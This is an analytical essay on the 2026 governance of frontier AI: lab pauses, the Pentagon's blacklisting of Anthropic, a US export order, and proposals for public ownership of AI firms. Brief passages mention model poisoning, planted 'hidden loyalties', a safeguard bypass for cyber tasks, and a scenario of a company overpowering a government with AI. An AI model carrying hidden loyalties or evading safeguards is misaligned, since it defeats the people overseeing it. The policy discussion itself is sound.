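The strongest evidence for the first reading is a delay that began before the Hugging Face incident. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its model Mythos from February to June, and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, which relays his remark, is otherwise sceptical of the company. If his account is right, Anthropic gave up a substantial competitive advantage in the months after it withdrew its promise to pause. The training delay in November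 did not follow an incident either. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is also some evidence for this reading, because the company had intended to sell the model.

Investors did not punish Anthropic for the November delay. Its shares rose by about 8% early on 30 November, though Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the stock that day for unrelated reasons.

Investors reacted less favorably in September, after Amodei's essay. The Nasdaq 100 lost more than $600 billion in two days as traders worried that slower development would mean less spending on chips. It recovered partly because Amodei and Altman said their companies would not cut investment. This suggests that investors will accept a few weeks' delay if they expect spending to keep growing, but they might not expect that during a long slowdown.

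The main reason to prefer the second reading is that most of the pauses were short. Apart from the Mythos delay, those with a known length lasted a few weeks. Free models trail the best commercial ones by about four months, according to figures from the research institute Epoch AI cited by Yeni Şafak. If a company stopped improving its models for that long while everyone else continued, free models could catch up with its own. Most of the 2026 pauses were too short to test whether a company would accept that.

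The companies also set the terms of the pauses. Outsiders never saw Anthropic's original training schedule, as Tech Trenches complains, and they cannot tell when pretraining starts. Conrad Stosz, a former head of the federal agency that tests frontier models, told the Associated Press that the companies were writing their own auditing standards instead of asking for more government oversight. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse, but doubts that the industry should police itself. He notes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it. A slowdown could help preserve that lead, although Anthropic's self-imposed delays shrank it.

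The premise that markets punish restraint is therefore too strong for pauses of a few weeks, and 2026 provides little evidence about longer ones. A better test would be a company that held back for six months without a public incident while a competitor took its customers. It would also help if companies gave evaluators their training schedules in advance, so the evaluators could confirm a delay. A lasting rise in the share of AI research computing power used for safety work would also be harder to dismiss as publicity. At Anthropic, that share was about 6% in a sample week in July.

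The most informative case would be one where METR said publicly that a model was not ready and the company's executives thought it was. Such a disagreement could arise as early as January, when Anthropic has to decide whether its security is good enough to begin the delayed training.

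## Anthropic and the US government: when the state and an owner disagree

METR can publish its doubts about a model, but it can't make Anthropic delay the model's release. The US government has much more power over the company and used it twice in 2026. In February and March, it tried to cut Anthropic off from federal and military business because the company would not drop two limits on how the armed forces could use Claude. In June, it ordered Anthropic to keep its newest models away from foreigners, and Anthropic took them offline for everyone.

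The fullest record of the first dispute is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin ruled mostly for Anthropic. Neither side disputed most of the facts in it. Her conclusions are less settled, because an appeals court in Washington has reached the opposite result on a parallel order.

### Two limits on military use

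American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and the Pentagon later got a dedicated version called Claude Gov. Anthropic's terms for military customers were looser than its commercial ones and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But they prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, which roughly means letting AI kill people without a human making the decision. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical way to stop prohibited uses.

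In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause permitting "all lawful uses". In January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his officials to put such a clause in every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the Pentagon's other suppliers would never hold a veto over it. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems. Alternatively, he might treat Anthropic as essential to national security, rather than a danger to it, and use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to provide Claude without the limits.

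Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. It was the first American company to receive this label publicly, according to a Reuters report in Newsmax's *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026). On 4 March Emil Michael, the official who had negotiated with Amodei and written the risk assessment, emailed him that they were "very close" to a deal.

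Anthropic could have afforded to lose the Pentagon as a customer. Its main agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, well under 1% of its revenue at its early 2026 rate. The ban on contractors was far more dangerous because Amazon, Google and Microsoft, Anthropic's main suppliers of computing power, also sell cloud services to the military. Taken literally, Hegseth's order would have made them choose between Anthropic and the military. Anthropic estimated that the government's measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. The government later conceded in court that no statute authorised the ban on contractors.

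### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts.

| | Law of 2010 | Law of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | The Pentagon's national security systems | A wider range of purchases, possibly including civilian agencies' after a review |
| Who might cause the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
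| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August | Lawful by two votes to one, 25 September |
| Position in early December | Blocked | In force |

Lin temporarily blocked the first designation on 26 March. On 8 April the Washington court declined to suspend the second. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during the US war with Iran, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

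The government at first warned that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off in the middle of an operation. Anthropic presented evidence, which the government did not rebut, that nobody at the company can reach a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and that the Pentagon tests each new version before installing it. The government then argued that Anthropic might secretly poison a future version. Lin found no real basis for suspecting this. She concluded that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them in public, which violated its right to free speech, and that they had given it no fair chance to respond. But she rejected its claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she stressed that the Pentagon could choose whatever AI supplier it liked.

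The Washington court read the 2018 law much more broadly. It held that a supplier can be a risk without hostile intent if its actions might limit a function the government considers operationally necessary, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*. Contract restrictions can therefore be enough. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor’s honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026)).

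Different wording in the two laws can explain part of this split, but not the disagreement about free speech. The First Amendment is the same in both courts, and the Washington majority rejected the free speech claim too.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), Morse thinks the full court will probably take the case, since it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. There was no news of a decision by early December. Until one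 comes, defence contractors still have to keep Claude out of the work that the 2018 designation covers.

### Why the government says a supplier should not set the limits

Voters choose a president, who commands the armed forces and appoints their leaders. Congress writes the laws the military must follow, and courts enforce them. If a company adds its own restrictions, its unelected executives are making military policy. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said much the same after the April ruling.

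On this view, "all lawful uses" already includes the limits that matter. A Pentagon spokesman said in February that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal and that the department did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If so, the government was refusing to give a private company a say over things the government had no plans to do.

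A supplier's limits also create a practical problem, because commanders need to know in advance whether they can use a tool, and a phrase like "mass surveillance" has no exact boundary. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty such limits create when the military depends on a supplier. If several suppliers each had their own limits, a commander would have to keep track of all of them.

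Finally, the government said it could not trust a supplier whose product nobody fully understands. At the May hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. This is a reasonable worry, and the hidden loyalties that Davidson and colleagues describe are an extreme version of it. But it applies to every company's models, as the government conceded in California.

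I think these arguments give the Pentagon a good reason to stop buying from Anthropic. They are a much weaker reason to stop other companies from buying, which is what Hegseth first ordered. The government did say that ordinary purchasing rules would not keep Claude out of products that other contractors supply. Lin replied that existing rules already deal with subcontractors and the Pentagon had never explained why they would not work.

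### Why Anthropic refused

Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. He said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. Michael complained that an executive had questioned one, but Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to it. Amodei also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

His case against autonomous weapons was mainly about reliability. Anthropic did not think Claude could do the job safely, and it knew more than the Pentagon about how Claude fails. A manufacturer makes a similar judgement when it refuses to certify an engine for a certain altitude, and nobody would call that a veto over the air force. But if a later Claude were more reliable than a soldier, Anthropic would need a different reason to refuse.

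The surveillance limit depended more on a political judgement. Anthropic worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, but it also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, American agencies can buy location and browsing data from commercial brokers, and may not need a warrant to do so. They never had enough analysts to assemble this data into a profile of every citizen. AI removes that obstacle without any change in the law, so a use can be lawful even though voters never had a chance to consider it.

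This is a strong argument for changing the law, but it less clearly entitles Anthropic to decide the rule in the meantime, beyond a seller's ordinary right to decline a sale.

Anthropic's best argument is about the punishment. Seventeen former national security officials, who had served under both parties, supported its request for a rehearing. According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, they noted that Hegseth announced the designation four days before he formally made it, and warned that no company could promise to develop its products safely if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked might get it blacklisted. This would matter even to someone who thinks Anthropic was wrong about surveillance, because a government that can punish one supplier this way can discourage all of them from setting limits.

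### Leaving it to Congress

Others would say that legislatures should draw these lines, not Hegseth or Amodei. The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is an internal directive that calls for appropriate human judgement over the use of force, and a secretary can rewrite it. Congress could put a version of it into law and also specify what the government may do with data it buys. Suppliers would then have less reason to write limits of their own, and a change of secretary or chief executive would not change the rules.

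Congress is slow, and somebody has to decide in the meantime. It might also pass a law that permits the uses Anthropic fears. Legislation only settles a dispute if it addresses the subject. Congress had already passed both of the laws that Hegseth used, but it wrote the 2010 law with foreign spies and counterfeit parts in mind, so the judges had to work out how such laws applied to a chatbot's terms of service.

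### The export order of June 2026

On 12 June the Commerce Department used national security export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Fortune, 2026). The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including some of Anthropic's own employees, but did not require a general shutdown. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to make sure it complied, according to the CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*. Presumably it could not check every user's nationality.

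Anthropic's explanation, as relayed by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, is that the government was worried about a way around the safeguards that stop Fable 5 from helping with certain cybersecurity tasks, such as finding flaws in software. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. This is only one side's account, and the government may have had evidence it did not want to share.

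Extending the order to foreigners inside the country was in line with American export rules, which treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national as exporting it, even if nothing crosses a border. The department can also impose a licence requirement on one company by letter, without publishing a general rule. It is not clear which provision the department used, or how long the restriction lasted.

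In a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Anthropic complained that it had not been given such a process.

### What the government can do without owning a share

A government can influence a company by buying part of it, but the US government already has at least four kinds of power over AI companies that don't require a stake.

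The simplest is procurement. The government can refuse to buy, insist on certain terms, or exclude a supplier from particular systems. This gives it little leverage over a company with plenty of other customers, unless it can also make those customers choose between the company and the government. The Washington ruling makes procurement more powerful, because officials can now treat a supplier's restrictions as a security risk.

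The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to accept contracts needed for national defence and to fill them ahead of other orders. Hegseth never carried out his threat to use it, so no court has decided whether it could have removed Anthropic's limits. The act's regulations let a company reject an order if the buyer will not accept its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was one of those terms. The government could have answered that it wanted the same software without a clause that Anthropic had no means of enforcing. Forcing Anthropic to train a new model without safeguards would have been a bigger step, since the company could have said it did not supply such a product.

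A president has limited power to take private property without Congress. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped Truman from seizing the country's steel mills during the Korean War, because no law had authorised the seizure.

Export controls may be the strongest of the four in practice. The June order showed that the government can use them to take a model off sale within hours, even within the United States. They are also harder to fight in court, because Congress exempted export decisions from the statute normally used to challenge government agencies. Anthropic relied on that statute for part of its victory in California. It could still have argued that the June order violated the Constitution.

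The government can normally classify only information that it owns or controls, or that somebody produced for it, so it cannot simply declare a commercial model secret. The main exceptions are nuclear weapons data and inventions in patent applications. But the government also decides which companies may handle its secrets. The Pentagon spent 18 months vetting Anthropic before giving it a Top Secret clearance, which a company needs for work involving Top Secret information.

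### Can private owners check a state?

People who want AI to stay in private hands can point to February 2026 as evidence. Davidson and colleagues fear that AI will replace the soldiers and officials whose refusal now limits what a ruler can do, but in this case the company supplying the AI refused. A state laboratory could not have refused so easily, because Hegseth or an official like him could have replaced its director.

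How well this works depends on how many other suppliers there are. Suppose the government needs only one willing company, and each of *n* capable companies would refuse with probability *p*, independently of the others. All of them refuse with probability

*p*ⁿ.

If *p* is 0.8, the refusal has an 80% chance of holding with one company but only about a 33% chance with five. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. In reality, companies also watch one another. Punishing one company makes the next refusal less likely, while support from rivals' staff makes it more likely. Employees of OpenAI and Google did file a brief on Anthropic's side, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

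The competition that stops one company from becoming too powerful therefore also makes it easier for a government to switch suppliers when a company refuses. If Anthropic had been the only company able to supply what the military needed, its refusal would have been a very strong check on the government, but Hegseth would have been right that a private company held a veto over the state.

Any such check also depends on the owner's beliefs, since an owner who shared a government's ambitions would not resist them. Google's management dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons a year before Anthropic's refusal, and nobody outside Alphabet could stop it.

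The June order shows the opposite kind of check. Officials interrupted the sale of two models that their developer considered fit for release, and no founder voting arrangement could have prevented this. So markets and owners do not have sole control over AI in the United States. The government can already stop a company, but only by using rules written for exports and military suppliers, which do not require it to show the public that a model is dangerous.

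Even if the full court sides with Anthropic, it will decide only whether Hegseth was allowed to blacklist a supplier over its terms. His January instruction, which covers the Pentagon's contracts with every other AI company, allows the military to use their models for anything lawful.

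## A public stake: the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act and its rivals

Hegseth had no votes at Anthropic, so he could threaten the company but could not replace the directors who refused him. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own half of every large AI company and hold half the votes. OpenAI has suggested a much smaller public stake, and Spencer Ackerman wants the state to take over the companies completely. Some of these proposals would give the public money without control.

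### What the Sanders bill would take

Sanders introduced his bill, the U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, on 18 June 2026. It would create a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund that holds assets on behalf of the public. The fund would get its shares through a tax on any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from one or more of these activities:

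- AI data centres
- chips and other hardware for training or running AI
- developing, distributing or selling models trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations
- researching or making advanced robots

The tax would therefore apply to chipmakers and cloud companies as well as frontier developers. Reason (2026) objected that Sanders had made more companies subject to the tax by counting money from all sources, but the bill counts only receipts from these AI businesses.

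Companies would pay the tax in newly issued shares. A company with 100 shares would give the Treasury 100 more. Since the company would receive nothing in return, each old share would be worth about half as much. At Anthropic's offer price, the fund's half of the company would be worth about $550 billion, and the founders' economic stake would fall from roughly 13% to 6.5%. Companies would also owe the Treasury one share for every share they issued later, including those they gave to employees, although Sanders calls it a one-time tax.

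AI companies with other businesses would have to separate them from AI within 90 days. Google, for example, could not keep its search engine and its AI laboratory under one owner, and the two resulting companies could not share directors or run joint ventures. The deadline is much shorter than the roughly two years AT&T took to break itself up after agreeing to in 1982.

The bill has made little progress. BillTrack50 (2026) listed one sponsor and no action after the Senate sent it to the Finance Committee on the day Sanders introduced it. Roll Call (2026) described it as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Democrats will control Congress from January, but the bill lapses when the current Congress ends. Sanders would then have to reintroduce it and get it past President Trump.

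The public seems much more supportive. Verasight (2026), a polling company, surveyed 1,690 American adults on 18 and 19 June. It reported that 69% supported requiring AI firms to transfer 50% of their stock to a public fund. Support was 64% when the question linked the policy to Sanders. The press release paraphrases the question, so it is unclear whether respondents heard about any of the policy's drawbacks.

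Support for government ownership depends a lot on how the question is worded. In August 2025, Napolitan News Service (2025) asked 1,000 voters whether it was appropriate for the federal government to take a significant ownership stake in a private company, and only 23% said yes. But 43% of the same voters favoured the government's recent purchase of part of the chipmaker Intel, with 38% against. Even more of Verasight's respondents, 81%, wanted the government to have the power to block risky AI systems, which doesn't require ownership.

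### Half the shares without half the control

Suppose the government simply acquired half of Anthropic's Class A shares, the kind the public can buy. All Class A shares together carry at most 49.9% of the general vote, so the government would have

0.5 × 49.9% ≈ 25%.

With their 50.1%, the founders would still elect the three directors chosen by general vote, and the trust would elect the other four. The government could therefore spend hundreds of billions of dollars and be unable to elect any directors.

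Sanders's bill deals with this by taking half of every class of share, whatever the company's charter says about how many shares it can issue. Anthropic would have to issue a second founders' share and a second trust share and give both to the Treasury. If each new share had the same rights as the original, the result would be very different:

| | Half of Class A | Half of every class |
|---|---|---|
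| General vote | 25% | 25% + half of 50.1% ≈ 50% |
| Three general board seats | None, if the founders oppose the government | Probably all three |
| Four trust-elected seats | None | A tie with the trust |

The fund would probably win the three general seats because some other shareholders never vote, so its 50% would be a majority of the votes cast. For the trust's four seats, the fund and the trust would have one share each and would have to agree before either could elect or remove a director. Under Delaware law, directors normally stay until shareholders elect their successors, so a deadlock would keep the existing four in office.

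This might weaken an existing safeguard. The trust would need the fund's consent to remove a director who supported releasing a dangerous model. OpenAI's foundation would also have to share its special right to appoint directors. The bill has no rule for classes with a single share or for resolving such ties, so the courts might have to decide what a second trust share could do.

The effect would be simpler at founder-controlled companies. If SpaceX's AI business became a separate company with the same types of share, Musk's voting power would fall from 82% to 41%, and the fund would have 50%.

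When Sanders announced the plan, he promised "equal representation on each company's board" (quoted in Reason's *Bernie Sanders' AI Wealth Fund Bill Shows That He Doesn't Understand AI*, 2026). The bill instead requires the fund to elect as many directors as its shares allow, which could be more than half the board at one company and less than half at another.

### Who would cast the public's votes

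A new body, the Independent Commission for Democratic AI, would manage the fund and vote its shares. The president would appoint seven commissioners for five-year terms, with the Senate's consent. No more than four could belong to the same party, and none could own shares in the companies or have worked for any of them in the previous two years. The commission would have to publish its votes every quarter.

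Commissioners would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. The directors they put on company boards would have the same goals and could pursue them even against the company's financial interests, and shareholders could not sue them for it. These directors would have more legal freedom to delay a dangerous model than any director of a public benefit corporation has now. But the bill does not rank the goals, so a director could vote to delay a model for safety or to release it because a delay would lead to layoffs.

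Critics can object that politicians would use the votes for their own purposes. If the government had controlled half of Anthropic's votes when it blacklisted the company in February 2026, it might have tried to replace the directors instead. Supporters can reply that the president would have to choose commissioners from lists that congressional leaders write, and could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

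These protections are weaker than they look. The Senate majority leader would write four of the lists and the Speaker of the House the other three, although the bill's summary, also titled *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, calls the lists bipartisan. A party that controlled Congress and the presidency could therefore choose most of the commission. The courts also might not enforce the limits on removal, since in 2025 the Supreme Court let Trump dismiss members of several independent boards while their lawsuits continued.

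The bill also forbids the commission to use its votes to coordinate the conduct of competing companies. This would stop it from running the industry as a cartel, but it would probably also stop it from voting to delay new models at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google simultaneously, even if each would accept a delay that also applied to the other two. The commission could delay one company's models, but competitors could then overtake that company, which is the problem Amodei and Altman said they wanted help with.

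### Where the dividends would come from

Sanders estimates that the fund would start with nearly $7 trillion. AP's *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership of AI* (2026) reports that he would use a 5% annual dividend to pay every American more than $1,000. That would cost about $350 billion a year. The bill authorises Congress to spend up to 5% of the fund's average value each year, less running costs, on direct payments, health care, education, housing and the environment, but it doesn't guarantee any particular payment.

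The fund would consist almost entirely of shares, and many AI companies pay no dividends. Since private investors would own the other half of each company, the companies would have to pay $700 billion a year in dividends for the fund to receive $350 billion. That is about ten times Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate. The commission could sell shares instead, although the bill says payments must not require it to. If it sold 5% of its holdings every year, its stake would fall from 50% to about 30% in ten years, and it would lose much of its control.

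The Treasury would pay nothing for the shares, and Sanders told AP that the public would not lose money even if the AI bubble burst. But if the shares lost half their value, the promised $1,000 would become $500. Still, one advantage of paying people from AI shares is that the payments would be largest if AI companies became very profitable, perhaps by replacing workers.

Alaska shows how uncertain such payments can be. The state invests part of its oil revenue in the Alaska Permanent Fund and pays residents a dividend each year. According to Sanders's bill, that dividend fell from $3,284 in 2022 to $1,000 in 2025. Reason attributes the fluctuations to the state government using the fund for its own budget.

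Norway, by contrast, wants its oil fund to earn a share of companies' profits without having to run them. The fund invests abroad in thousands of companies and reportedly can own no more than 10% of any one. According to Reason, politicians can spend only about 3% of the fund a year. Norway's politicians and public still argue about which companies are ethical enough to own, and a fund with half the votes in every AI company would face much fiercer arguments.

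### Sharing the money without the votes

In April 2026, two months before Sanders introduced his bill, OpenAI proposed a "public wealth fund" that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. Sam Altman had also been privately suggesting a government stake to officials, according to Fortune (2026). The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026) reported that by July OpenAI had proposed that each leading American AI developer give 5% of its equity to a fund like Alaska's. The talks were at an early stage, and it was unclear whether the other companies would agree.

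A 5% stake in OpenAI would be worth about $42.6 billion at the company's March valuation, according to *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake* (Ziady, 2026). If the fund paid out 5% of that value annually, every American would get about $6 each year. Even if all the companies covered by Sanders's bill gave 5% of their shares, the payment would be only about $100. OpenAI's foundation alone appoints the company's directors, so a government with 5% of the ordinary shares could not choose any of them.

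Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed another way to share the money in 2020. Under their Windfall Clause, AI companies would promise to give away part of any extraordinary profits, such as those above 1% of the world's economic output. That threshold is now over $1 trillion a year, more than any company has ever earned. Such a promise is easiest to obtain early, while the company seems unlikely ever to have to pay. OpenAI adopted a profit cap based on a similar principle but later abandoned it.

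The clause would not limit a company's power. In Cotra's scenario, a company could keep its best models for itself and overpower a government without first making a trillion dollars. If it did make the money, somebody would still have to force it to pay.

The Windfall Clause has one clear advantage for people outside the United States, because it was meant to benefit humanity as a whole. Sanders's bill declares that AI is built on "the collective knowledge of humanity" and must benefit humanity, but it pays only people in the United States. A Kenyan writer whose work helped train a model would receive nothing and have no vote. Norwegians would lose money, because the new shares would dilute their fund's large holdings in American technology companies. The bill's argument for public ownership applies equally to foreigners, though American voters might reasonably want the proceeds spent at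 home.

### When the regulator owns shares

The US government already owns shares in many companies. In August 2025 it acquired about 10% of Intel for $8.9 billion, much of which it had already promised the company as grants. The stake peaked at $61 billion and was worth roughly $41 billion in October 2026, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*. So the public has made a large paper profit, but Intel said the government would have no board seat and would normally vote as the board recommended.

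The government had plenty of influence over Intel anyway. Trump demanded that its chief executive resign, then suggested the 10% stake to him a few days later. At U.S. Steel, the government obtained a "golden share" that lets it veto some company decisions. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* describes both deals. A golden share is almost the opposite of OpenAI's 5% plan, since it gives the government control but not much money. Congress could use one to block the release of a dangerous model without taking half of any company.

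Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, told CBS that the government is supposed to be a neutral referee and should not own some of the teams. In the Cato Institute's *President Trump's Equity Deals and the Senate Defense Bill*, economist Douglas Holtz-Eakin asks who would get a contract if the Pentagon owned stock in one supplier and a competitor offered a better price. Thierer similarly worries that officials would favour particular companies.

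Taking the same percentage of every AI company, as both Sanders and OpenAI suggest, would mostly solve that problem, but not the conflict between safety and profit. If a new safety rule reduced the value of the covered companies by 10%, Sanders's fund would lose about $700 billion, and each American's annual payment would fall by about $100. A politician who supported the rule would have to explain that to voters. The government already has a milder version of this conflict because it taxes company profits.

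OpenAI's plan raises the same concern on a smaller scale. According to The Irish Times, the company hoped that giving the administration a financial interest would help remove political obstacles, at a time when officials were holding up the release of new models. If the stake made officials less willing to delay a model, the public could end up less protected in return for slightly more money.

Wilkins and Tucker (2026) reply in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* that critics of government stakes overlook their "civic dividends". The Sanders bill at least directs its commissioners to consider public safety and requires them to publish their votes. The current deals have fewer safeguards. DeHaven says the administration built its portfolio without legislation, and Trump was considering a government stake in Nvidia while personally holding tens of millions of dollars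 in its shares. The White House says outside institutions manage his investments independently.

### Compensation and lost investment

The legal scholar Ilya Somin argues in *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (Somin, 2026) that Sanders's plan violates the Takings Clause, which requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property. Sanders calls the measure an excise tax, and Congress does not have to compensate people for taxing them. So the dispute is over whether taking half of a company counts as a tax.

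Somin has a strong case. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that the government had to compensate raisin growers whom it had required to hand over part of their crop, and it might rule the same way on shares. Sanders's lawyers could answer that companies would issue new shares rather than surrender anyone's existing ones, but shareholders would lose half their stake either way. If the government had to pay, it would owe $7 trillion, roughly what it spends in a year, and the fund would no longer be a free source of wealth.

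Many ordinary savers would lose money in their retirement accounts, but most would gain overall if Congress divided the benefits equally. A $7 trillion fund would be worth about $20,600 per American. Someone with $20,000 of AI shares would lose $10,000 and gain a claim worth about $20,600. Someone with about $41,000 of shares would break even, assuming the tax did not reduce the companies' total value.

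That assumption is doubtful because of the tax on later share issues. Suppose a company is worth $100 billion after the initial tax, so that its private shareholders own $50 billion of it. It wants to sell $10 billion of new shares to build a data centre that will add $15 billion to its value. The fund would get an equal number of new shares for nothing:

| Owner | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Fund | $50 billion | $57.5 billion |
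| Existing private shareholders | $50 billion | $47.5 billion |
| New investors | None | $10 billion |

The data centre is worth $5 billion more than it costs, but the existing private shareholders lose $2.5 billion. If the company raises an amount *I* and the investment adds *R* to its value, they gain only when

*R* > 2*I*.

Companies could avoid this by borrowing or investing their own revenue. Young companies often cannot, and Anthropic had just sold tens of billions of dollars of stock to pay for computing. Start-up investors would also know that they would lose half their shares if the company succeeded. The bill is meant to stop existing companies from moving abroad to escape it, but it can do little to stop people from founding new ones there. Someone who wants AI development to slow down might not mind these effects, but the tax would discourage a useful medical model as much as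 a dangerous one, and it would apply in the United States while Chinese developers continued as before.

### Taking over the companies completely

Full nationalisation, which Ackerman called for in October 2026, would avoid some of these complications. If the state owned every share, there would be no tied votes with trustees and no private shareholders demanding profits. A single owner could also order all the American companies to pause together, which Sanders's commission probably could not. For someone who thinks the race between companies is the main danger, this is the best argument for taking 100% instead of 50%.

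Full state ownership would cost much more, though. Buying the companies covered by Sanders's bill would cost around $14 trillion at the valuations he uses, if the courts required full compensation. Full state ownership would also remove some useful checks, because the companies would have no share price and no other shareholders. When half the shares are in private hands, a falling share price can be a sign to the public that officials are managing a company badly, and other shareholders can object.

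A nationalised AI laboratory would also be easier for officials to misuse. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick tried to obtain 51% of Pure Lithium, a battery start-up, in July 2026, and the company refused, according to the Cato Institute's *The Battery Startup That Turned Down Secretary Lutnick’s Federal Takeover Attempt*. A nationalised laboratory could not refuse officials, so they could drop limits like Anthropic's on surveillance and autonomous weapons unless Congress wrote those limits into the nationalisation law.

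## Building AI in public hands: national models and joint projects

A government can build public AI without taking over an existing company. It can train its own models, as Switzerland has done, or join other governments in a project large enough to replace the leading private developers. A national model costs comparatively little and leaves the private developers in business, while a joint project would cost hundreds of billions of dollars and give a few governments, mainly the American one, control over the most powerful AI.

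### The case for a public option

Computer security expert Bruce Schneier argues in *Public AI as an Alternative to Corporate AI* (Schneier on Security) that the US government should fund foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other people adapt for particular uses. The government would offer them as a public service, like roads or the postal service. Companies could still sell their own AI, but to compete they would have to match or beat the public model's price, quality and ethical standards.

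Schneier also wants more public say in how developers build AI. An agency that ran a public model would have to decide whether to train it on copyrighted works, who gets access when computing power is short, and how to license police or medical uses. Companies now make most of these decisions in private.

How much pressure a public model puts on companies depends on how good it is. Suppose a company's model is worth *F* to a customer, while the public model is worth *G* and costs *c* to use. The customer will pay the company at most

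*F* − *G* + *c*.

A translation office might value the company's model at $100 a day and the public one at $95. The public model costs $5 a day to run, so the company can charge the office no more than $10. A software firm that wants AI to write whole programs might value the company's model at $1,000 a day and the public one at only $50. The company can charge up to $955, so the public option hardly helps the firm.

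### Apertus and Sarvam

Two Swiss federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, built the language model Apertus with the national supercomputing centre and released it in September 2025. It comes in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (weights). The team trained it on 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, from 1,811 languages, using up to 4,096 chips (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, *Apertus*, 2025).

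A common rule of thumb estimates the computation needed for training by multiplying parameters by tokens and then by six. For the larger model, this gives

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 6 × 10²⁴ operations,

about a third of what OpenAI used for GPT-4, which it released in 2023. If each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and cost $2 to $3 an hour, the run would have cost roughly $10 million. This is a rough estimate that leaves out salaries and earlier experiments. Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments for the coming year come to about that much every 75 minutes.

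The Apertus team published the weights, the training code and everything needed to reconstruct the training data. Anyone planting a hidden loyalty in the model would have to do it in material that outsiders can inspect. The team also left out web pages whose owners had opted out of AI crawling by January 2025, even where it had older copies. Schneier wants the public to have a say in this kind of decision, but here university researchers made it.

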